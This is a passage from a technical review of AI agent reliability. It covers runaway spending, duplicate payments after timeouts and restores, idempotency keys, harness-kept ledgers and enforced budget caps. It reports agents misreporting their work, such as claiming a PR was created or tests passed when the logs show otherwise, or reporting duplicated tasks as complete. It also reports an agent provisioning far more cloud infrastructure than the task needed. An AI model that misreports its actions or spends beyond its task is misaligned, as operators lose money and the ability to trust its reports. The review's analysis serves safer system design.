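The mechanism counts are rough. When a second person labelled the entries independently, the two raters agreed only moderately on the mechanism (kappa 0.44), and none of the three groups above was among the two they could identify reliably. They agreed well on the type of report, such as an unfixed bug or a feature request (kappa 0.837), but the figure of 63 has less support than that suggests because they did not score which entries were confirmed overruns. The labels they did score classified 82 of the 110 entries as bugs.

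Khan does not estimate how often overruns happen. The data could not support an estimate, because Khan chose the projects partly for their budget settings or complaints about runaway spending, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. Khan also checked 20 popular projects without filtering for budget problems and found candidate cases in 12. Only one person coded that sample, often from a title and first comment, but the result suggests that the problem extends beyond the catalogued projects.

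Most individual losses are modest. The largest, which dominates the catalogue's total, was about $2,150. One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a compaction loop. This can happen when the summary and the standing instructions together still exceed the length that triggers compaction, so the harness immediately compacts again. Anthropic fixed that user's problem within two days of the report, but a later report of the same pattern cites at least ten others from August to December 2025.

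### A $6,531 bill for scanning a hobby network

In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and asked it to index DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet engineering. Lan Tian (2026) recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the agent introduced itself to the network's members and mentioned a deadline the following week.

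According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent decided it needed five servers with 48 processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It wrote a template of this setup for CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for building infrastructure from a written description, then applied the template repeatedly, duplicating the whole setup. The operator found out about a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have handled the task.

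At least two errors contributed to the bill. The agent chose enormous servers for a small network, which was bad judgement that a perfect record of past actions would not have prevented. It also built the same setup several times, which looks more like state loss, since an agent that knew the first copy existed would have had little reason to build another. CloudFormation does not allow two setups with the same name in one region, so the agent probably gave each copy a new name or put it somewhere else. InfoQ does not report how much of the bill came from the duplicates.

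Other people may have added to the cost. Lan Tian's post has sections on "gaslighting" the agent and wasting its network traffic, so some members of DN42 were deliberately misleading it. The case is well documented for this field, but it is not a clean example of an agent losing track of state by itself.

### Where the $47,000 loop comes from

The most frequently repeated story about a runaway agent involves four agents that researched market data. Two of them got stuck in a conversation with each other that ran for 11 days and led to a $47,000 bill. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production Safe Agent Loop* presents the story as fact.

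The story of the $47,000 incident comes from one first-person account. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it to a Medium post that the outlet Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer as Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* attributes the system to GetOnStack, a team that was developing a product to prevent this kind of failure. It also warns that the account is promotional.

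The weekly costs do not add up to the headline figure either. ZenML and Anhaia both list $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, a total of $25,658, which leaves more than $21,000 unexplained. The retellings also differ on how the team found out. Anhaia writes that nobody knew until the invoice arrived, but Data Party THU writes in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* that the team watched the bill rise from week to week.

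Something like this loop may well have happened. It is plausible that one agent kept asking for help and the other kept asking it to clarify, because neither had a rule for ending the conversation. But the articles that mention the $47,000 all depend on the same source, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. It is also unclear whether the agents lost track of state, since both could have kept replying even with a complete transcript.

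### Timeouts and idempotency keys

Suppose an agent tries to pay a plumber's $300 invoice through a payment service, and the request times out. The table, based on the scoring in *RetryBench*, shows how many payments the plumber receives in each of the three situations that the agent can't tell apart from the timeout alone.

| The agent's next step | First payment failed | First payment still in progress | First payment went through unseen |
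|---|---|---|---|
| Pay again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay again with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The key in the table is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. It works as follows:

1. Before paying, the agent or its harness creates a unique label and sends it with the request.
2. The service stores the label along with the result of the payment.
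3. If no reply arrives, the agent resends the same request with the same label.
4. The service finds the label in its records, makes no second payment, and returns the original result.

The protection lasts only as long as the service keeps the key, which is 24 hours in RetryBench's scenarios. The payment company Stripe also rejects a reused key if the request details have changed.

RetryBench counts a retry as justified if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. An empty list of recent payments proves neither. An agent that retries on that basis may avoid a duplicate payment, but only because the first attempt happened to fail.

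### How often agents duplicate an action

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs. The agents used six simulated services to do routine office and software work, such as billing customers, emailing a summary or deploying a program. Li injected faults into the services' replies and compared each agent's actions with a hidden log of what had actually taken effect.

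The table shows how often a duplicate resulted, leaving out one model that did not complete all the tests.

| What happened to the first request | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It worked, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It worked, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in progress and took effect later | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

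These percentages apply only when such a fault occurs, so they don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. Runs without a fault produced no duplicates.

The strong models do well when a reply gets lost because they check whether the action worked before trying again. This check fails when the request is still in progress, because the agent finds nothing and sends a second request. In the last row of the table, the agent sees no error and makes only one request. Its record is correct when it acts, so this is a network fault, not state loss, even though the record is wrong afterwards.

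The agents' waits before checking did not prevent duplicates. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a request that was still in progress created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services that show new items only after a delay. In Li's mail service, for instance, a sent message takes 120 seconds to become searchable. If a message goes out 90 seconds after the agent's request, it becomes searchable at 210 seconds. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and waits 120 more will search at 150 seconds, find nothing, and send the message again.

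Agents created fewer duplicates when they had no way to check whether an action had gone through. The strong models' duplicate rate was 13% for actions they could not look up afterwards, compared with about 30% for other actions that had no protection against repeats. These models asked a human operator in 87% of cases when they had no lookup tool, but usually trusted the tool's result when they had one.

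Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem when there is no key and no known limit on how long a request may stay in progress. The proof compares two situations that start with the same timeout. In the first, the request will never take effect, and in the second, it will take effect after a delay δ. An agent that reliably finishes the job in the first situation must resend the request within some time T. If δ is longer than T + λ, where λ is the time a completed action takes to become visible, the agent can observe no difference between the two situations before it resends. It therefore resends in the second situation too, and the original request then takes effect as well.

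Waiting before checking is reliable when the maximum delay is known. When every delayed request took effect after exactly 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking got the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait got the correct result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Using keys was faster than waiting. It was also more reliable when delays varied, giving the correct result in 92% of runs. When the delay was always 90 seconds, the two-minute wait gave the correct result more often than keys did (99% against 91%). In the original setup, only two of the services' actions accepted a key. Li then let agents attach a key to every action that a repeat could duplicate, without telling them to use it. Agents used keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to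 4%. No duplicates occurred in the 432 cases in which an agent resent a delayed request with its original key. The remaining duplicates from delayed requests came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or, in two cases, created a new key for the retry.

Duplicates can also come from software between the agent and the services it uses, because many programs automatically resend a request that times out. When Li added this feature, the share of runs in which every action took effect exactly once dropped from 72% to 50%. Each lost reply now produced a duplicate before the model received any result, so the agent's history did not record the extra action.

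Every task ended with a sentence asking the agent to do each thing exactly once. Removing that sentence raised duplicates from 58% to 71% for delayed requests, and from 12% to 22% for faults that an immediate check could have resolved. Real users seldom add such a sentence, so agents may do somewhat worse outside the experiment when these faults occur.

Users are unlikely to learn about a duplicate from the agent. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, and in 80% it also did not list any action as uncertain.

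### Why a rewritten request defeats the key

An ordinary program retries by resending its stored request unchanged. A language model may write the request again, and the new version can differ in wording even if it means the same thing. If the key used to detect duplicate requests depends on the wording, the retry's key won't match the original.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) use a key of this kind in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. Their software computes the key by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, the full content of the request and the approximate time. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and changing one character of the text changes the whole code. If the agent first pays the plumber with the note "Invoice 118, March" and later writes "March invoice 118", the service receives two different keys and pays twice.

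Their software avoids this when it handles the retry itself, because it resends the original request and key. But when the model starts a new call, for example after a compaction that dropped the first one, even an identical request gets a new key if it falls into a later time interval.

Leaving the note and the time out of the calculation would solve these problems, but a key based only on the recipient and the amount would make the service treat two genuine $300 payments to the same plumber as one. A safer approach is to create a random key once for each intended payment and have the harness attach it to every attempt, whatever the model writes. Li recommends this too, since it would also have prevented the duplicates from agents that changed their keys. The harness still has to work out whether a new call is a retry or a new payment, which is easy right after a timeout but harder a hundred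 steps later.

Mansoor and colleagues combined their keys with a check before each retry. In simulated tasks with injected faults, their agent created significantly fewer duplicates than one without these safeguards. The comparison favored their method because they told the other agent to retry without checking and not to use keys. They also tested only one small model, and the result does not separate the effect of the keys from that of the checks.

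Leaving the key in the model's input is also risky, because the model can pick the wrong one. RetryBench gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and, in some versions, a second, invalid key. With only the correct key, Luna retried safely in all 40 decisions. When the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried safely in only 10 of 40, used the invalid key in 11, and left the task unresolved in 19. When the same invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", Luna retried safely in 39 of 40.

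Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right every time. All three models had to answer without reasoning first, so the effect may be smaller in normal use. Still, an agent's input often contains labels from several operations, and a harness that attaches the key itself does not depend on the model to pick the right one.

### Repeats after a restore

Restoring a checkpoint can erase the original key, such as a payment reference, that a service uses to detect duplicates. *ACRFence* gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank carries it out. The agent then crashes during the next step, and the harness restores it to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. Its history no longer includes the transfer, so it generates a new reference and pays again. The bank finds no match for the new reference, and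 Bob receives $1,000.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank and the model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code. The agent duplicated the transfer in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. This is a small test of one model, but the result is unsurprising, since the restored history contained no record of the first transfer. The failure clearly meets both parts of the test for state loss, because the agent's record was wrong and an agent that knew Bob had his money would have had no reason to send more.

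Li's encouraging results with keys do not apply here. The agents in that study could reuse a key because it was still in their history, but in this case the restore had removed it. A reference stored outside the model before the transfer would have survived the restore.

The harness can also repeat an action without the model choosing anything. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, a separate study from the overrun catalogue, tested how five agent frameworks continue after an interruption, using scripted tasks and no language model. The frameworks behaved quite differently:

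- LangGraph did not repeat completed work after a planned pause, but it did so after a sudden crash, even though it had saved a record of that work.
- CrewAI ran completed steps again when restored from a checkpoint, although its documentation promises to resume "without re-running completed work".
- LlamaIndex Workflows repeats the part of a step that comes before a pause. Its documentation says so and tells developers to make that part safe to repeat.

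Khan also tested runs that were waiting for a person's approval. If several processes resumed the same run at once, one approval could trigger the action several times. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the action. A company that runs its agent on two servers could therefore pay an invoice twice after a manager clicks "approve" once. Khan measured whether these failures can happen and makes no claim about how often they do.

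Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and tools and found public reports of repeated or stale actions for every one, including repeat emails from CrewAI and repeat charges in the automation tool n8n. Google warns in the documentation for its own framework that rewinding a session cannot undo effects on outside services.

The paper's proposed defence, also called ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It is supposed to ignore details that naturally change, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and the recipient. If the new call matches an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without sending the call to the bank. If the call differs, for instance in its recipient, ACRFence blocks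 it, shows the agent what it did before, and requires it to declare that it is starting a new branch of work.

Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence yet, so nobody knows how often its comparison would be wrong. Legitimate repeats are probably the hardest calls to judge. If a user owes Bob two payments of $500, the second has the same amount and recipient as the first, and ACRFence could report it as paid without sending any money.

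## Records kept outside the model

Summaries, restores and the model's own mistakes can introduce errors into the model's input. An external ledger, such as the list of constraints described earlier, is a record that ordinary software keeps outside the model, so compaction does not change it. The ledger can hold instructions or track the agent's actions or spending, and the harness can show it to the agent or use it to block an action.

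### Who writes an entry, and when

| Ledger | What it holds | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending meter | Tokens, money or tool calls used | Harness | Before and after each paid call |
| Action log | Each tool call and its result | Harness | Before and after each call |
| Task file | Steps finished and steps left | Often the model, sometimes software | After each step |
| Store of standing instructions | Rules that currently apply | The user, or a program that reads the user's messages | When the user states or withdraws a rule |

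Suppose the agent pays the plumber's $300 invoice. If the harness logs the payment only after the reply arrives, a crash between the request and the log entry leaves no record, and the resumed agent pays again. If it logs the payment only before sending the request, the entry can't show whether the money went out. A safer harness makes one entry with the payment's idempotency key before sending the request and another with the result afterward. If the harness restarts and finds only the first entry, the agent has to check with the payment service or ask a person whether the payment went through. Databases have used the same method, called write-ahead logging, for decades.

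Two entries also help with shared budgets. Before a call starts, the harness can reserve the most the call could cost, then replace that amount with the actual cost when the call ends. In the folder example, the harness would have set aside $1.80 for the sub-agent's 90 pages. The parent would then have seen 80 cents left, enough for 40 pages, instead of $2.60.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a common format for such entries. Each entry records the time and step, who acted (the user, the model, a sub-agent or the harness), the permission the action relied on, and hashes of the input and output text. It also includes a hash of the previous entry, so a program can detect later edits or deletions. A counter shows how often the agent has used each approval, which would help with the earlier problem of an agent that paid an invoice twice after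 one click on "approve".

The harness has to keep these records where the agent can't change them, because an agent can edit files and its own saved notes. The records take little storage or time to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's implementation, an entry averaged 524 bytes, and most kinds of entry took about 12 to 22 microseconds to write.

### Why the harness should write the log

Suppose the agent has to copy 40 scans to an archive drive and then delete the originals. The drive fills up after 37 copies, and the last three commands return an error. The two records might look like this:

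- **Notes by the model:** "Copied all 40 scans to the archive. Next: delete the originals."
- **Log by the harness:** "Copies 1–37 succeeded. Copies 38–40 failed: disk full."

If the harness compacts the history at this point and the agent resumes from its notes, the agent will delete the only copies of three documents. The harness's log is safer because it records what each command returned, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

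Agents' reports can differ from their logs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in thousands of real coding sessions. The average report mentioned about one action in eleven, which is unsurprising because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But some reports also described actions that were missing from the logs. One agent reported "Created PR #117", meaning a request to merge its code, but its log contained only commands for inspecting existing work. Another reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files without running them.

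The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its closing message to the user resembled the plan instead of the log. If an agent's notes had the same tendency, they would be least reliable just after it changed its plan, when it needs them most. The comparison was coarse because it sorted all actions into six types. An agent may also take more care over notes for its own use than over a closing message.

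Agents also misjudge how far along they are. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents end every message with a label for the current stage of the task, then checked the labels against the simulated environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct label at least 87% of the time before their first action and after the task was complete, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. Most of their wrong labels named a stage that had already passed. Leaving aside a formatting problem, GPT-6 Astra's labels were always correct during the middle of the task, but only 48% were correct at the end.

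Wrong labels do not always lead to wrong actions, and some runs succeeded despite them. But if a harness copied these labels into a task file, the file would list finished steps as unfinished, and an agent resuming from it could repeat those steps.

Some systems therefore restrict who can change the task file. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, outside software maintains the file under fixed rules. Sub-agents can't write to it, and the coordinating agent can change an entry only when preset conditions hold. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing each outcome with its evidence and listing pending checks separately. In the archive example, the entry would be "37 files in the archive folder, listed at 14:05", and the three missing files would be listed under pending work.

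Evidence of what a command did matters even when the harness writes the log. A log of the move commands that destroyed Anuraag Gupta's files could have been accurate without showing that anything was wrong.

### Ledgers that inform and ledgers that block

Some ledgers are only added to the model's input as text, which the model can ignore. With others, a program checks each proposed action against the ledger and blocks any that conflict with it.

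Anthropic offers two features for managing spending. The one described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, which the company calls a "soft hint, not a hard cap". With the one described in *Session budgets*, the platform adds up the cost itself and stops sending new requests to the model once the total reaches the limit.

Most stores of standing instructions tell the agent the rules without enforcing them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' rule files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Claude Code's hooks are small programs that run at set points. According to Anthropic, a hook can inform the agent by inserting text when a session starts, or enforce a rule by blocking a command before it runs.

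*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for customer service. Its software copies every record the agent looks up into a ledger and shows the model the whole ledger before each step. When the model proposes a change, such as a refund, a program checks it against the ledger and the shop's rules.

In one test, a customer wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money refunded to a Mastercard. The agent agreed and proposed the refund. The shop allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file, and the ledger showed that the customer had paid by gift card. The program blocked the refund and sent the agent the reason. After the customer accepted a refund to the gift card, the agent tried again and the refund went through.

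The ledger was right in that case, but a ledger can also be wrong. Uddin and colleagues therefore update it only when the agent successfully reads a record. This keeps out changes that the agent merely assumed had worked, but it also means that after a refund, the ledger keeps the old order details until the agent looks the order up again. When a ledger conflicts with what the agent believes and either could be wrong, the safest response is to reread the actual file or account.

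In the retail tests, the average success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.6% with the model Kimi K2.5 and from 33.6% to 58.1% with MiniMax M2.5. These gains combine the effects of informing and blocking. The telehealth tests had no blocking rules, but the success rate still rose by 7.5 to 10 points with each of three models. That suggests the display helps by itself, although there were only 20 telehealth tasks.

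In the telecom tests, the success rate fell for all three models, from 90.8% to 76.5% for Kimi K2.5. The simulated customers could change settings themselves, so the ledger may often have been out of date. But Uddin and colleagues classify nearly all the telecom failures as required steps the agent left out, and don't establish whether outdated entries caused the omissions.

### Does it help to show an agent its budget?

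Two experiments on agents' budgets appear to disagree. In the first, Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, 2025) tested Budget Tracker, which tells an agent after every tool call how many calls it has used and how many remain. They tested it mainly on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web.

Budget Tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the BrowseComp benchmark from 12.6% to 14.6% when the agent was limited to 100 searches and 100 page visits. With a limit of 10 of each, the agent with the tracker scored 12.8%, about the same as the agent without it at the limit of 100, while using 40.4% fewer searches and costing 31.3% less per question. When both agents had a limit of 10, the tracker raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% but also raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question.

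The second experiment, from *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026), separated the effect of a limit from the effect of mentioning it. In 5,835 runs, two small open models tried to repair short, faulty programs. On each turn, the model submitted a complete program and learned how many hidden tests it passed. The main comparison ran each of 136 tasks four times per condition, with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

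Some agents under the cap received a sentence stating the budget. Others received a placebo sentence of similar length that described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap enforced, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
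| Cap enforced, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap enforced and announced | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap lowered the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task by a factor of about twelve. Much of the reduction in tokens came from stopping runs that would have failed anyway. Without a cap, a quarter of the runs continued until they reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

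Announcing the cap did no better than the placebo. It did 2.8 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. Showing a countdown of remaining tokens on every turn also made no clear difference. Agents solved 58.0% of tasks with the countdown and 58.7% with an equally frequent neutral message.

Stating a token budget without enforcing it may do little to limit token use. In the row for this condition, agents were told that they had 1,532 tokens, but 121 of 544 runs still continued to the hidden ceiling, about 26 times that amount, compared with 136 runs when the budget was not stated. The agents told of the unenforced budget had no running count, so they would have had to estimate their own use.

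The type of task can't fully explain why the two experiments disagree, because Budget Tracker also helped with code. On 500 software bugs, with a limit of 50 tool calls, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 36.8% to 55.4%. Several other differences could matter:

- **Advice.** Budget Tracker's instructions also recommend a strategy for each level of remaining budget. With more than 70% left, for example, a search agent should send three to five varied queries at once. The advice may have helped more than the count.
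- **No placebo.** Liu and colleagues compared their agent with one that had no added text. By that standard, announcing the cap would have looked useful in the other experiment too, since it beat silence by 4.4 points. The placebo beat silence by 7.2, which is far less than the 18.6-point gain on software bugs but more than most of the gains in web search.
- **Room to adjust.** An agent with 50 tool calls can explore less, test sooner or drop a poor lead. An agent with two attempts at a short program has few such choices.
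- **Units.** An agent that knows it has ten calls left can plan ten steps. One that knows it has 900 tokens left still has to predict how many its next answer will need, and models forecast that poorly. Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds for this reason.

The models also differed. Rerunning the software-bug test separately with the count alone, the advice alone, and a neutral text of equal length would distinguish the first two explanations from the rest.

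Both experiments measured correct answers, solved tasks and cost, but not harm, so they don't show whether an agent that can see its budget deletes fewer files or sends fewer duplicate payments. It could do more damage. Budget Tracker advises an agent with under 10% of its budget left to make only essential calls. That is sensible for web searches, but an agent clearing out a folder might skip listing the contents first to save a call. Anthropic warns that a budget far too small for a task can make the model refuse it or stop early, and an agent that stops halfway through moving files can leave them in disorder. Researchers could test this by giving agents a clean-up task that contains a trap and varying only the displayed budget.

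### How ledgers fail

A counter that tracks an agent's usage can lose its count when the software around it restarts. Docker keeps the budget counters for its agent software in memory, so restarting the server sets them back to zero even if the agent resumes an old conversation. Anthropic's token countdown can also reset. If a developer's harness compacts the history, the server has no record of earlier usage, and the countdown returns to the full amount unless the harness passes on the remaining figure. An agent that has used 100,000 of its 128,000 tokens would then see 128,000 remaining instead of 28,000.

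Conversely, if the harness resends the full history and also subtracts past usage, the countdown falls too fast and the model finishes early.

**Actions outside the logged tools.** A harness logs the calls that pass through it, but one call can start many actions that the log doesn't list separately. The script that followed the Windows junctions deleted 55,550 files, and a log of tool calls would have a single entry for the command that started it. Similarly, the running total in Anthropic's session budgets covers model tokens, web searches and running time, so it would not have included the $6,531 that the agent scanning DN42 spent on Amazon's servers.

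Shah and Kathrotia tested how much a log of tool calls misses. They planted faults in 120 simulated runs, such as a summary that dropped a user's constraint or a restore that let the agent reuse an old approval. The log alone was enough to detect 16.7% of the faults, while their full record, which also covers summaries, saved memories and restores, was enough for 98.3%. They designed both the record and the faults, so the higher figure is probably optimistic. They acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the problem of actions that bypass the log.

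**Stale entries.** An entry can be correct when the harness writes it and wrong an hour later, like the comparison of the two leases in the folder example. Instructions go stale too, and the constraint extractor's list would keep them because it only grows. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which, once facts had reversed, a memory that only gained entries worked worse than no memory. Removing contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

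Timestamping each entry lets the harness require a fresh reading before a destructive action. But timestamps give little protection if the agent can replace the whole ledger, as Alexey Grigorev's agent did with Terraform's state file.

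## Hard limits on spending, steps and deletions

A hard cap is a limit that software enforces regardless of what the agent's record contains. It can work even after the agent loses track of state, because the agent doesn't have to know how much it has spent or how many files it has deleted. The cap fails if the software checks it too late, counts the wrong thing or leaves the agent another way to do what the cap is meant to limit.

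### A spending cap checked in advance

A harness can't know what a model call will cost until the call ends, because the price depends on the length of the answer. But it can estimate the most the call could cost from the length of the input, the longest answer it will accept and the provider's prices. Before each call, it applies this rule:

> money spent + money reserved + estimate for the next call ≤ cap

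If the rule holds, the harness reserves the estimate, as in the previous section, and refunds whatever the call doesn't use. Otherwise, it refuses the call.

Suppose the cap is $10.00, the agent has spent $9.20, and the next call could cost up to $0.60. The total could reach $9.80, so the harness allows the call. The call costs $0.50, which brings spending to $9.70. Another call with the same estimate could bring the total to $10.30, so the harness refuses it.

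Reservations matter most when several calls run at once. Without them, two sub-agents sharing a $10 limit can both see that $9.20 has been spent and each make a $0.50 call, bringing the total to $10.20. If the first sub-agent reserves $0.60 before its call, the second finds only $0.20 available and has to wait or stop.

The harness has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both sub-agents could check the balance before either reserves anything. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which lets only one process use the balance at a time. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a software layer for running agents. It separates a "preflight" check, which can reject an unaffordable call but doesn't reserve money, from the reservation itself.

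A limit on an agent's actions can fail if it counts only completed actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 but requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the requests arrive. A rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third, but it also counts transfers that fail, so these still use up part of the limit.

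### Tests with competing sub-agents

Khan tested the cap rule in *Token Budgets*, which also contains the overrun catalogue. In each trial, three sub-agents tried to make one call each to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. A call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, so three would cost 69. The harness estimated 31 per call.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Cap | Calls made per trial | Trials over the cap |
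|---|---|---|---|
| One counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed budget, split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed budget, split three ways | 100 | 3 | 0 of 30 |

The typed version uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that only one part of a program holds a given value. When a parent agent splits its budget, it gives up the original. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it twice, so programmers find these mistakes before the agent runs.

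The locked counter stayed within the cap just as well, so the typed version mainly protects against programming errors. With a single agent, a four-line counter using the same estimates stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

An agent can stay under a cap without doing any work. At the cap of 60, the typed version gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the estimate for one call, so none could start. The locked counter allowed only one call because two reservations of 31 would have exceeded the cap. If the sub-agents had taken turns, the refund from the first call would have left room for a second.

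Khan set the model to give the most predictable answers, so the 30 trials were nearly identical. They show that the race can happen, but not how often it happens in practice. The unlocked counter also stayed within the cap whenever the cap was large enough for all three calls. A harness with this bug could work for months with large budgets, then fail the first time a budget is too small to cover every call.

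Khan also compared the typed budget with five existing controls on an agent stuck retrying a task, with a cap of 2 cents. Three limited the number of steps, and two tracked money but checked the total only after each call. All five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, while the typed budget never did. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, step limits let spending reach about 14 times the cap. These caps are so small that a single call uses up much of the budget. With a cap of $10, a control that allows one call too many would usually be good enough, but a step limit would still only loosely limit spending.

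### Estimates that are too high or too low

A harness that estimates costs cautiously can refuse calls that the agent could afford. Khan's standard method reserved four to six times what calls actually cost. At that rate, the harness would reserve 60 to 90 cents for a 15-cent call, so it might refuse the call if the agent had 80 cents left.

In a trial with Rig, a Rust agent framework, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a spending cap of 5 cents. The agent completed 22 and the harness refused the other 18, although about a fifth of the money was still unspent. Four sub-agents sharing the same cap also stayed within it, but one made 11 calls and another only 2, because the money went to whichever requested it first.

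Better estimates waste less of the budget. An adaptive method typically reserved about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens before each call brought the estimate close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

Estimates that are too low are more dangerous, because the rule guarantees that spending stays within the cap only if no call costs more than its reservation. Reasoning models can break this condition. According to Khan, providers charge for hidden reasoning that can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and a limit on the answer's length doesn't cover it. Khan recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning first. For example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds at most about 1.5 cents to a call, and the harness can add that amount to each reservation.

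The harness also depends on the provider to report what each call used. Khan cites four bug reports from the agent framework Pydantic AI in which these figures were missing or wrong, and simulated the effect on a 2-cent cap:

| Usage the provider reports | Sessions over the cap | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| Half | 666 of 1,000 | 13.9% |
| A fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 137.9% |
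| A tenth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 354.4% |

The harness cannot detect the problem from its own ledger, which contains only the reported figures. In a matching simulation where only a fifth of usage was reported, comparing the ledger with the actual bill every three calls reduced the average excess to 22.9%. Some commercial caps depend on similar figures. Anthropic notes that the spending gateway it offers companies using Claude Code enforces its cap using its own cost estimate, not the provider's bill.

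### When a refund is unsafe

A harness should refund a reservation only when it knows what happened to the call. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a user allows two payments and the parent agent assigns one each to sub-agents A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
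3. The harness assumes that A has failed and refunds its payment to the parent.
4. B uses the refunded payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The user has now made three payments with a budget for two, although every allocation followed the rules. Zhu and Wang would keep the budget for A's payment reserved until the service confirmed the result or proved that the payment could no longer happen. A timeout would not be enough to release it. If nobody can establish what happened, the harness counts the reserved amount as spent. *Agent libOS* similarly charges the full reserved amount for an unclear call unless a better measurement is available. The drawback is that an unreliable service can gradually use up an agent's budget even if most of its failed calls cost nothing.

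Zhu and Wang also show that sub-agents that have lost contact with each other cannot safely share the same unspent money, since neither can tell whether the other has used it. Dividing the money beforehand lets both continue, but one may run out while the other has plenty left.

The code that enforces a cap can have bugs. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a library for coordinating agents, reports two in an early version. One let a parent agent give a sub-agent a negative budget, so a parent with $10 that gave minus $5 would have ended up with $15. The other let agents keep running after they had spent their dollar budget. The next version fixed both.

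### Agent Contracts

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) combines several caps in one specification, a contract that can limit an agent's tokens, web searches, rounds of work, running time and spending. The run ends if the agent exceeds any one limit or if a cancellation signal arrives from outside. An agent can pass work to sub-agents, but their budgets can't add up to more than its own.

In 50 research tasks shared among three agents, no set of budgets broke this last rule. However, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The rule limits the budgets that agents receive, but the software checks their token use only between actions, so a single long answer can exceed the budget before the next check. When Khan tested Agent Contracts with a check before each call, it stayed within the cap as reliably as the locked counter did.

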